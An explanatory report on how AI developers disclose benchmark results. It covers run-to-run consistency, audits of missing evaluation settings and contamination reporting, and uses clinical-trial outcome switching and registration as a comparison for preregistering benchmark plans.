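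One simple measure is pass^k, the share of tasks that a model solves in all k attempts. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 17%. A model that always solves 60% of tasks, has an even chance on another 20%, and always fails the rest has the same average score but a pass^5 of 61%.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, was tested three times on *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems. It solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once (pass@3) but only 14 all three times (pass^3). On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an Opus and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model could not repeat it consistently. Pass^k is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to work unsupervised, while pass@k is more relevant to someone assessing whether an attacker could succeed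 once.

### Selection disclosures

For each headline score, a developer should state:

- how many model variants, prompts, settings and runs it scored on the benchmark, including those it discarded;
- how it chose the reported result, and whether it fixed that rule before seeing any scores;
- every benchmark it ran on the model, with the scores or a reason for leaving them out;
- the average and range across runs, and the share of tasks the model solved every time;
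- the uncertainty, the method behind it, and whether it applies to these tasks or to similar ones as well.

The number of variants is the hardest figure to define, because a developer may test thousands of intermediate versions during training, many of them only to check that nothing has broken. A workable rule would be to count every version that could have supplied the published score and report routine checks separately. The exact count matters much less if the developer also publishes the chosen version's score on new tasks.

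Outsiders usually cannot verify how many results a developer obtained or how it chose which to report, though a dated public plan would make the selection rule easier to check. Repeated runs are expensive on some agent benchmarks. A developer that can afford only one run should say so, and should not present a 1-point lead as an improvement.

For most scores, the disclosure would be short, as in this invented example: "We compared three prompts on 100 separate tasks, then ran the best one five times on all 500 benchmark tasks. Model A solved 70.4% of the tasks on average (range 69.2% to 71.6%) and solved the same 61% in every run. The 95% interval for similar tasks is ±3.6 points, based on the variation between tasks and runs."

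## Audits of what developers publish

Several research groups have measured how often developers already disclose details like these. They compare published reports with a list of required items and count the gaps. The counts depend a lot on which documents the researchers search and how much detail they require to count an item as disclosed.

### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, is by far the largest audit. It covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and its website shows which details are missing from each result.

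Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For an agent benchmark, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included an evaluation plan or run limits.

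The database has results from both developers and third parties for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. Third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers filled in 0.0%.

For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Scores that came only from the developer were most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and much rarer on safety benchmarks (0.8%). In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of those (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper also gives a rate of 7.2% for all pairs with more than one reporter, which is probably lower because most of those pairs have no shared metric to compare.

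The 51.9% is a rough figure. The threshold is the same for every benchmark, so a difference of one question on a 15-question AIME paper exceeds it. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right for 77.4% of a sample of 200, so some of the disagreements may be between different tests. One of the widest gaps is on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

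Reuel and colleagues also scored the documentation of each benchmark on 28 fields, such as its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of them (10.7%). This low score reflects gaps in the database more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. Most of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, and the database had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%.

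No benchmark record linked to a preregistration. Preregistration is probably rare, but this result is weak evidence of that, because Evaluation Cards seems to have added a preregistration field that its sources do not supply.

### Why a field may be empty

An empty field in the database can mean that the developer never published the setting or that nobody copied it over. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes this shared database, which supplies the results. Volunteers contribute logs from evaluation software and scores scraped from leaderboards and papers. The project accepts partial records and leaves unknown settings blank so that it can include as many results as possible.

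Leaderboards often contain little more than a table of scores, so the record of a result may omit a setting that the developer published in an appendix. One of Reuel and colleagues' examples is a GPT-4o result from HELM, a Stanford project that releases individual model replies. The record lists the harness version as "unknown".

A few large sources without settings also lower the totals. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats in their collection equal weight, 23% of the records included a temperature, compared with about 6% of the combinations in Evaluation Cards. The 0.0% for developers may be especially misleading because software can copy settings automatically from the logs of common evaluation programs, but developers usually publish their scores in PDFs and blog posts.

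An audit that searches only one kind of document can exaggerate the gaps in disclosure. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined whether developers of code-writing models disclose how ethically they sourced them, using 20 items per model. Model cards alone had no evidence for 55% of the items. Adding papers, dataset descriptions and other documents reduced this to 34%. For example, none of the 26 model cards had the standard field for carbon emissions filled in, but some of the technical papers discussed emissions. The pattern may be different for benchmark settings.

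The required fields are also an odd selection. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU depending on the harness. MMLU is not an agent benchmark, so a result on it could pass Reuel and colleagues' test without naming the harness. A developer could also publish the effort setting, the harness and the number of attempts, and still fail for leaving out the temperature. Contamination does not affect the completeness score, though Reuel and colleagues plan to add a field for it. The 96.5% is therefore good evidence that people can't rerun most tests from the public database, but weaker evidence that the scores can't be interpreted.

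Even disclosing every setting would not reveal every problem. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results answer by answer. On one reasoning benchmark, the official replies from one of the models, Pythia, were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly higher. The researchers could find this error only because HELM had published the replies.

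### The STREAM standard

Other researchers have read a few reports closely instead of counting fields in a database. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for this in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemicals or biological agents, but most of its 28 criteria would suit any benchmark:

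| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how the developer chose them if it used a subset |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version and any active safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
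| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. For the model version, the minimum is to identify the version tested and state whether it is the one the company released. If it isn't, full credit also requires an estimate of how much the tested and released versions differ in capability. Readers of o3's FrontierMath score had no such estimate. No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones.

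Some details could help an attacker or reveal a company's methods. A company may leave these out if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. This statement, called an *attestation*, counts as disclosure. It is a sensible answer to companies that cite security as a reason to publish nothing, though readers have to trust that the independent party saw enough to judge.

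STREAM counts only what is in the model report. If the experts' scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper, the report fails that criterion. McCaslin and colleagues reasonably want readers to have all the evidence in one place, but this means a failed criterion is not proof of secrecy. The standard also covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it thoroughly.

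### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports as some of the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed.

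For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately. All three then discussed the grades, settled a few disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. The researchers counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently by treating alternatives such as human and automated grading as one criterion.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were not met at all. The unmet criteria included giving sample questions, describing elicitation in full, and specifying what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

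Scores for individual tests were lower than this combined total. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Anthropic's report also covered a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether Opus 4 had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, which would reveal little and carry much less risk of contamination than releasing the test.

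### The Virology Capabilities Test

Sometimes a report discloses a relevant detail without explaining how it affects the score. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can work out what is going wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI disclosed in the o3 report that it used a multiple-choice version with one correct option. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that OpenAI's models had made no progress on this skill.

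SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that requires identifying every correct option. The newer model, o3, scored 44%, about a quarter higher than o1's 35%.

Reed and colleagues think the easier format may no longer distinguish the two models. A model can answer a single-choice question by recognising one correct statement, but it must judge every option to answer a question in the harder format. OpenAI's use of an early version of the test, with slightly different questions, could also explain the result, or chance could have hidden a real difference.

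SecureBio recommended the harder format after the o3 report was published, so OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format it used might hide differences between strong models. It did something similar for ProtocolQA in the same report, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

Mixing formats can also distort comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model scored higher than experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took the harder format and Gemini took the easier one. Reed and colleagues note this mismatch in a caption, but it makes Gemini look better than a fair comparison would.

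### Who reports train-test overlap

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, October 2024) contains the first count of developers that report overlap. The researchers examined the main models of 30 developers, searching papers, technical reports and company websites for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". They gave a developer a 1 if it had published either its training data or overlap figures with a clear description of the method, and a 0 if it had not. Developers that scored 0 could reply or supply more information.

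Nine developers passed. Four of them had released their training data, and the other five were OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method. Most of the others, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, had published no analysis.

Zhang and colleagues did not judge how good the methods were, so a developer could pass with a weak one. Apple passed because it had filtered test items out of its training data, which counted as an overlap of zero. GPT-4 also passed, although Zhang and colleagues describe a case where OpenAI's analysis seems to have missed contamination. OpenAI had reported none on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but an outsider found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones. Spiesberger and colleagues later tested filters, including GPT-4's, and found that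 they missed most near-copies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no items, found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed overlap. The drop from nine out of 30 to zero is partly due to a change of sample, because the index does not include the four developers that had released their data. But it does include four companies that passed in 2024. The models in the table are those listed on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

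| Company | Model that passed in 2024 | Model that failed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | o3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 | Qwen 3 |
| Writer | Palmyra X V3 | Palmyra X5 |

This suggests that a company that publishes an analysis for one model will not necessarily repeat it for the next. However, the newer assessment may have been stricter, so the four companies may not all have become more secretive.

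### Transparency scores

The index's overall scores are less useful for judging benchmark claims, because only four of the 100 items concern a model's capabilities, one of which covers overlap. Other items cover topics such as water use and whistleblower protection. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, without adequately disclosing overlap. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

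The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the latest change as a decline in transparency, but they also replaced many of the items. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they set stricter criteria for several items and scored four companies for the first time. The new companies can't account for the whole drop, because OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Harder items might explain much of it. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2025, AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

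Seven companies submitted their own reports, while Wan and colleagues prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, perhaps because they knew where to find the information or published more of it when asked. For the other six, the researchers used AI agents to help search for disclosures and reviewed every item by hand. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) automates more of the process by generating searches for 23 topics and collecting evidence from model reports, blog posts and code repositories. This should help audits miss fewer disclosures, although software can also misclassify a vague statement as a real answer.

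### Reports from late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for reports from late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly supports this, since it gives scores at several effort settings and reasons for leaving out tasks.

Published disclosures still have gaps. Anthropic's admission about the June 2026 mathematics problems is better than no disclosure, but it would not pass Zhang and colleagues' test. Readers could not find the number of items in Astra's hallucination test, which is one of STREAM's simplest reporting criteria. These examples come from two companies and mostly from tests outside STREAM's scope, so they can't establish an industry-wide trend.

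SecureBio, an outside evaluator, gave a more complete report. It said that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, with at least ten runs and no refusals, and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. The report includes the confidence interval that OpenAI and Anthropic left out in 2025 and the human comparison that Google left out. The margin probably covers only the variation between runs. For it to be this narrow and also cover the uncertainty from the choice of questions, the test would need tens of thousands of questions.

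## Registered and published outcomes of clinical trials

Auditors of model reports can count missing details, but they can't check whether a developer published the results it planned to, because developers rarely announce a plan. Medical researchers usually have to announce one, and for more than twenty years auditors have compared those plans with the published articles.

### How a trial commits to an outcome

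Before a trial starts, the researchers write a *protocol*, a detailed plan that an ethics committee has to approve. The protocol names the primary outcome, which the researchers normally use to calculate how many patients they need. They or the sponsor then enter a summary in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The registry dates each version of the entry and keeps the earlier ones, so anyone can see what was changed and when.

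ClinicalTrials.gov recommends defining an outcome by five elements, which Fusco, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues list in *Evidence that multiplicity in outcome definitions could introduce selective outcome reporting*. For an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug, they might be:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Blood pressure |
| Measure | Systolic pressure, taken with an automatic cuff |
| Metric | Change since the start of the trial |
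| Aggregation | Average for each group of patients |
| Time | 12 weeks |

If a trial's registry entry gives the outcome only as "blood pressure", the researchers can decide the other details after seeing the data. Two measures, two metrics, two methods of aggregation and three time points make 24 possible outcomes that match the entry. A plan to report a score on SWE-bench Verified would be just as vague if it did not specify the harness and settings.

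To compare a trial's plan with its article, an auditor:

1. finds the last protocol or registry entry from before the trial began;
2. lists every outcome in it, with the time of measurement;
3. searches the article and its appendices for each one;
4. notes which outcomes are missing, which have moved between primary and secondary, and which are new;
5. checks whether the article discloses these changes.

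Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, for example if new evidence shows that a measure is unreliable. CONSORT allows such changes if researchers disclose and explain them in the article. Only undisclosed changes count as outcome switching.

### Ten chances to find an effect

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This means that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a trial of a useless drug has ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is

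1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Outcomes in a real trial are usually related, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 29%, still nearly six times the intended 5%.

A reader who knows that a trial measured ten outcomes can require a p-value below 0.005, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%. But if the article presents the one significant outcome as if it were the only one planned, the reader has no reason to make this correction.

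### Study 329

In 1994, SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents with major depression. The 275 patients in Study 329 took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or less. The protocol also named six secondary outcomes.

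A 2001 article about the trial called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) shows, from company documents released in litigation, that the trial found no benefit on any of the eight outcomes in its protocol.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) later reanalysed the patients' data according to the original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant and was well below the 4 points defined in the protocol as meaningful for patients. Le Noury and colleagues also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paroxetine group.

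The 2001 article reported significant benefits on only four outcomes, none of which appears in any version of the protocol. The company's internal report had compared each drug with the placebo on 28 variables in two versions of the data, making 56 comparisons for paroxetine. If the drug did nothing, on average 2.8 of these would be significant by chance, half of them in its favour. Measures of depression also tend to be correlated, so four favourable results are weak evidence that paroxetine worked.

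According to the company's report, the four outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. If that is true, nobody picked them because they favoured paroxetine, and the article's fault was that it didn't disclose the change. But the report does not include the plan, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a copy without getting one. The company told them that the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not misleading.

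Le Noury and colleagues disclose that two members of their reanalysis team had worked for GSK's opponents in legal cases. This matters less because the team followed GSK's own protocol and published their data.

In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including allegations about the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, 24 years after publication. The following April, Retraction Watch reported in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) that a court had dismissed a lawsuit demanding a retraction. The journal had still not finished its review at that time.

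### The gabapentin trials

Gabapentin (Neurontin) entered the US market in 1993 as an epilepsy drug. Its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, also sponsored trials for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) quotes marketing documents that recommended a "publication strategy" for most of these uses. The company would run trials and publish the results "if positive", without seeking approval for those uses. Doctors could already prescribe the drug for unapproved uses, and published articles could encourage them to.

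The documents became public because consumers and health insurers sued Pfizer. In a 2009 paper, Vedula and colleagues used them to compare the planned outcomes with the published ones. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the company had sponsored 21 trials for these uses. Internal documents were available for 20 of them, and 12 of those led to a publication.

In eight of the 12 published trials, the primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol. The protocols for these 12 trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The publications omitted six of these and reported four as secondary. They presented 28 outcomes as primary, 12 of which were new. When a planned primary outcome had no significant result, the company either did not publish the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome.

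ABC News reported in *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated* that Pfizer said it was "untrue" that it had tried to mislead doctors, and pointed out that the 2009 analysis originated in a report for litigation. The senior researcher had written an expert report for the plaintiffs' lawyers. That is a reason to check the comparison carefully, but it doesn't explain the differences between the protocols and the publications.

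These cases can't show how common outcome switching is, because the documents came to light only after someone sued. To estimate that, auditors need a sample of trials selected regardless of whether anyone suspects switching.

### Four audits of published trials

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues drew the first good sample from the files of two Danish ethics committees. Their paper, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), compared the protocols of 102 published trials, approved in 1994 and 1995, with the resulting articles. In 82 trials, the protocol or the article defined a primary outcome. The two documents differed in major ways in 51 of these (62%), and none of the articles acknowledged a change.

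| Discrepancy | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| The article demoted a planned primary outcome | 26 |
| The article omitted a planned primary outcome | 20 |
| The article promoted another planned outcome to primary | 12 |
| The article introduced a new primary outcome | 11 |

(Some trials had several discrepancies.)

The motive was often unclear. The changes favoured significant results in 16 of the 51 trials and non-significant results in 14. In the rest, the changes were mixed or their direction was unknown. Some changes that appear to favour a non-significant result may have removed a significant result that made the new treatment look worse.

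Chan and colleagues found clearer bias across all the outcomes in each trial. Statistically significant outcomes were more likely to be reported in full, and for benefits the odds were 2.4 times as high. If 50% of the other outcomes were fully reported, for example, 71% of the significant ones would be. Asking the researchers did not help much, because 42 of the 49 who replied to a survey said they had no unreported outcomes, although their own protocols or articles showed that they did.

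Anyone can read a trial registry, unlike an ethics committee's files, which are open to few outsiders. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include several leading journals, began requiring registration as a condition of publication. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined how well this worked, using 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. According to NEJM Clinician, all of the trials had appeared in 40 often-cited journals in 2008.

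Fewer than half of the trials (147) had an adequate registry entry. Another 89 had no entry, and 45 were registered only after they had finished. In 39 entries, the primary outcome was missing or unclear, and three entries were both late and unclear. Among the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) showed signs of a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the discrepancy in 23 of these, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured significant results.

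Ewart, Lausen and Millian (2009), in *Undisclosed changes in outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found the same rate in a separate sample. In 34 of 110 trials (31%), researchers had changed a primary outcome since registration without saying so. They had changed a secondary outcome in 70%.

The rate was similar among trials published in 2024. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues randomly sampled 130 of these trials from across medicine. They counted a trial as prospectively registered if it was registered before it started or less than 30 days afterward. 69 trials (53%) met this definition, and 24 of those (35%) had substantive changes to a primary outcome.

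Among trials registered late, the median delay was 632 days. By then, researchers may have most of a trial's results and can register whichever outcome looks best. Of the trials not registered on time, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions had required timely registration. One researcher extracted all the data, so a few classifications may be wrong, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

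### COMPare

Most audits publish a rate of misreporting and leave the individual articles uncorrected. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to correct each misreported trial as it appeared. They chose five leading journals that the CONSORT group listed as endorsing its guideline: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They checked all 67 trials these journals published from 19 October to 30 November 2015.

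For each trial, the researchers looked for a protocol from before the trial started and used the registry entry only if they could not find one. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the article for them, a second checked the work, and a senior member of the team repeated it. The researchers counted a change to the planned outcomes as correctly reported if it was declared in the article. The work took one to seven hours per trial.

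One NEJM article shows why checking the outcomes took so long. The plan for a hepatitis C trial included the share of patients with no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The article gave a figure for "week 4", which the journal's editors took to be this result. But the figure came from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment, so Goldacre and colleagues coded the planned outcome as unreported.

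Across the 67 trials, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals letters about 58 trials (87%), and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
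|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The 87% figure makes the misreporting seem more serious than it was. NEJM articles correctly reported all but one of their primary outcomes, yet 20 of the journal's 22 trials needed a letter, nearly always about secondary or added outcomes. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious failure. Goldacre and colleagues had not planned to report a figure of this kind when they began, and they said so in their article, as CONSORT would require.

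NEJM rejected every letter. Its editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", that they lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Lack of space is a weak excuse for articles that added several unplanned outcomes. Few readers will spend hours comparing the documents, and NEJM's own editors made mistakes when they tried. The editors gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the coding of the hepatitis trial, and Goldacre and colleagues rebutted all six.

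*JAMA* also published none of the letters. It complained that they were repetitive and gave numbers without naming the outcomes. That was a fair criticism of the early letters, which had to fit the journal's word limit and referred readers to a website for details. The later letters named every misreported outcome, but *JAMA* did not publish those either.

*The Lancet* printed 16 letters, on average 150 days after receiving them, and its editors never gave their own view. The *BMJ* put both of its letters online and corrected one of the two trial reports.

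Many of the trials' authors replied in *The Lancet*. Goldacre and colleagues discussed the replies in a companion paper and thought most showed a misunderstanding of what correct reporting requires. The trial authors did find two outcomes that the team had overlooked in the articles. Two errors among 756 reported discrepancies is a low rate, although there may be others in trials whose authors never replied.

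### The objections from *Annals*

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the most detailed criticism. They posted all five letters online and warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality.

The COMPare team matched outcomes by meaning and preferred protocols to registry entries, so critics were wrong to object that it merely looked for identical wording in a registry entry and an article.

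The editors also argued that plans can be poor and that improving them is not bad science. They wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They are right about that, but COMPare accepted any change disclosed in the article. *Annals* said it asked authors to label added outcomes, yet only 6% of the added outcomes in its articles had a label.

A better argument was that protocols matter more than registry entries. According to the editors, early entries are often vague, outdated or wrong, and registries do not routinely check them against the protocol. Mathieu and colleagues' finding of 39 missing or unclear outcomes supports this. A protocol is longer, defines outcomes more exactly and describes the analysis, so a mismatch with the registry may only show that someone filled in the registry form badly. The evidence on Study 329, gabapentin and the Danish trials came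 from protocols.

None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began. One article said its protocol was available on request, but when Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the sponsor, Gilead Sciences, replied that it was confidential, and *Annals* had to correct the statement. The date matters because researchers can amend a protocol during a trial, and a late version may already contain the switched outcome. For another *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

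In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication with their articles, a change it said it had planned before the dispute. The requirement was sensible given the journal's own argument, because a registry entry publicly fixes the date and main outcome, and the protocol supplies the details.

The editors reviewed the disputed articles and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials, and they may well be right. COMPare measured how often articles departed from their plans but did not assess whether a discrepancy affected a trial's conclusion, so its rates don't show how often articles mislead readers. Still, readers can't judge the effect of a change unless they are told about it.

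### Whether registration worked

These audits suggest that registration made outcome switching visible but did not end it, and that vague and late entries made some of it hard to detect. The rates broadly support this, but they are easy to misread.

| Audit | Trials compared | Source of the plan | Trials with a changed primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 82, approved 1994–95 | Protocol | 62% |
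| Mathieu and colleagues | 147, published 2008 | Registry | 31% |
| Goldacre and colleagues | 67, published 2015 | Protocol or registry | 19% (omitted outcomes only) |
| Cristea and colleagues | 69, published 2024 | Registry | 35% |

Undisclosed changes remained common among registered trials, but the drop from 62% to 31% does not show that registration halved switching. Protocols contain more detail than registry entries, so comparing them with articles reveals more discrepancies. The later audits also leave out trials without a usable entry, whose researchers may have been less careful. For similar reasons, the small rise from 31% to 35% is not evidence that switching became more common, especially as the margin of error for the 35% figure runs from 24% to 47%.

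The case that registration makes outcome switching visible is weaker. An auditor could compare the planned and published outcomes of 147 of the 323 trials (46%) in Mathieu and colleagues' sample and 61 of the 130 (47%) in Cristea and colleagues' sample. In the latter, 69 trials had timely entries, but two entries were too vague and six articles did not name a primary outcome. Switching would therefore have been invisible in more than half the trials in each sample. Only 101 of the 323 earlier trials (31%) and 37 of the 130 recent ones (28%) had both an adequate entry and an article that matched it. These two figures do not rule out progress, because the recent trials came from a wider range of journals and had to meet a stricter registration deadline.

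The audits differ on how often researchers switch outcomes to get a significant result. Mathieu and colleagues found this in 19 of 23 cases, but Chan and colleagues found almost as many changes away from significant results as toward them. In a 2015 review cited by Goldacre and colleagues, the share was about half. An undisclosed change therefore justifies a closer look at a result but does not prove manipulation.

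Registration dates would also be harder to rely on in a registry of benchmark plans than in a trial registry. Recruiting patients leaves records, so an auditor can usually find out when a trial began. A developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, look at the score and register the plan the next day. The entry's date would be reliable evidence that the plan came first only if the developer could not have run the test earlier, for instance because someone else held the questions.

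## What happened when trial reporting rules changed

Testing whether a rule changed what researchers do requires comparing trials that came under the rule with trials that did not. Comparing trials' planned and published outcomes shows only how often they differ. Nobody has assigned these rules at random, so the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change made for other reasons divides the trials into groups. The usual weakness of these experiments is that something else changed at the same time.

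### The journals' condition of 2005

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would require trials to be registered. Researchers starting a trial on or after July 1, 2005 had to register it before enrolling the first patient if they wanted to publish in these journals, as Oostrom explains in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). Researchers with trials already under way had until September 13, 2005. The editors could refuse an article, though they could not fine anyone. Refusal matters to drug companies as well as academics because sales representatives cite published trials to doctors.

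Timely registration became much more common. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) examined phase II and III (later-stage, pre-approval) drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. The share registered on or before the start date rose over the years to a plateau of about 80%. The journals weren't solely responsible for the rise, since a 2007 US law also requires registration for many trials. The 80% figure leaves out trials that never entered the registry. Cristea and colleagues, who included such trials, found that only about half of the trials in their sample were registered on time.

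### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute adopted trial registration before the journals required it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared the institute's large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease from before and after the change.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
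|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes that way.

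This is a before-and-after comparison. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so it can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. A placebo was used in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the difference. Drug companies had contributed money or medication to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have led to more favourable results, if anything.

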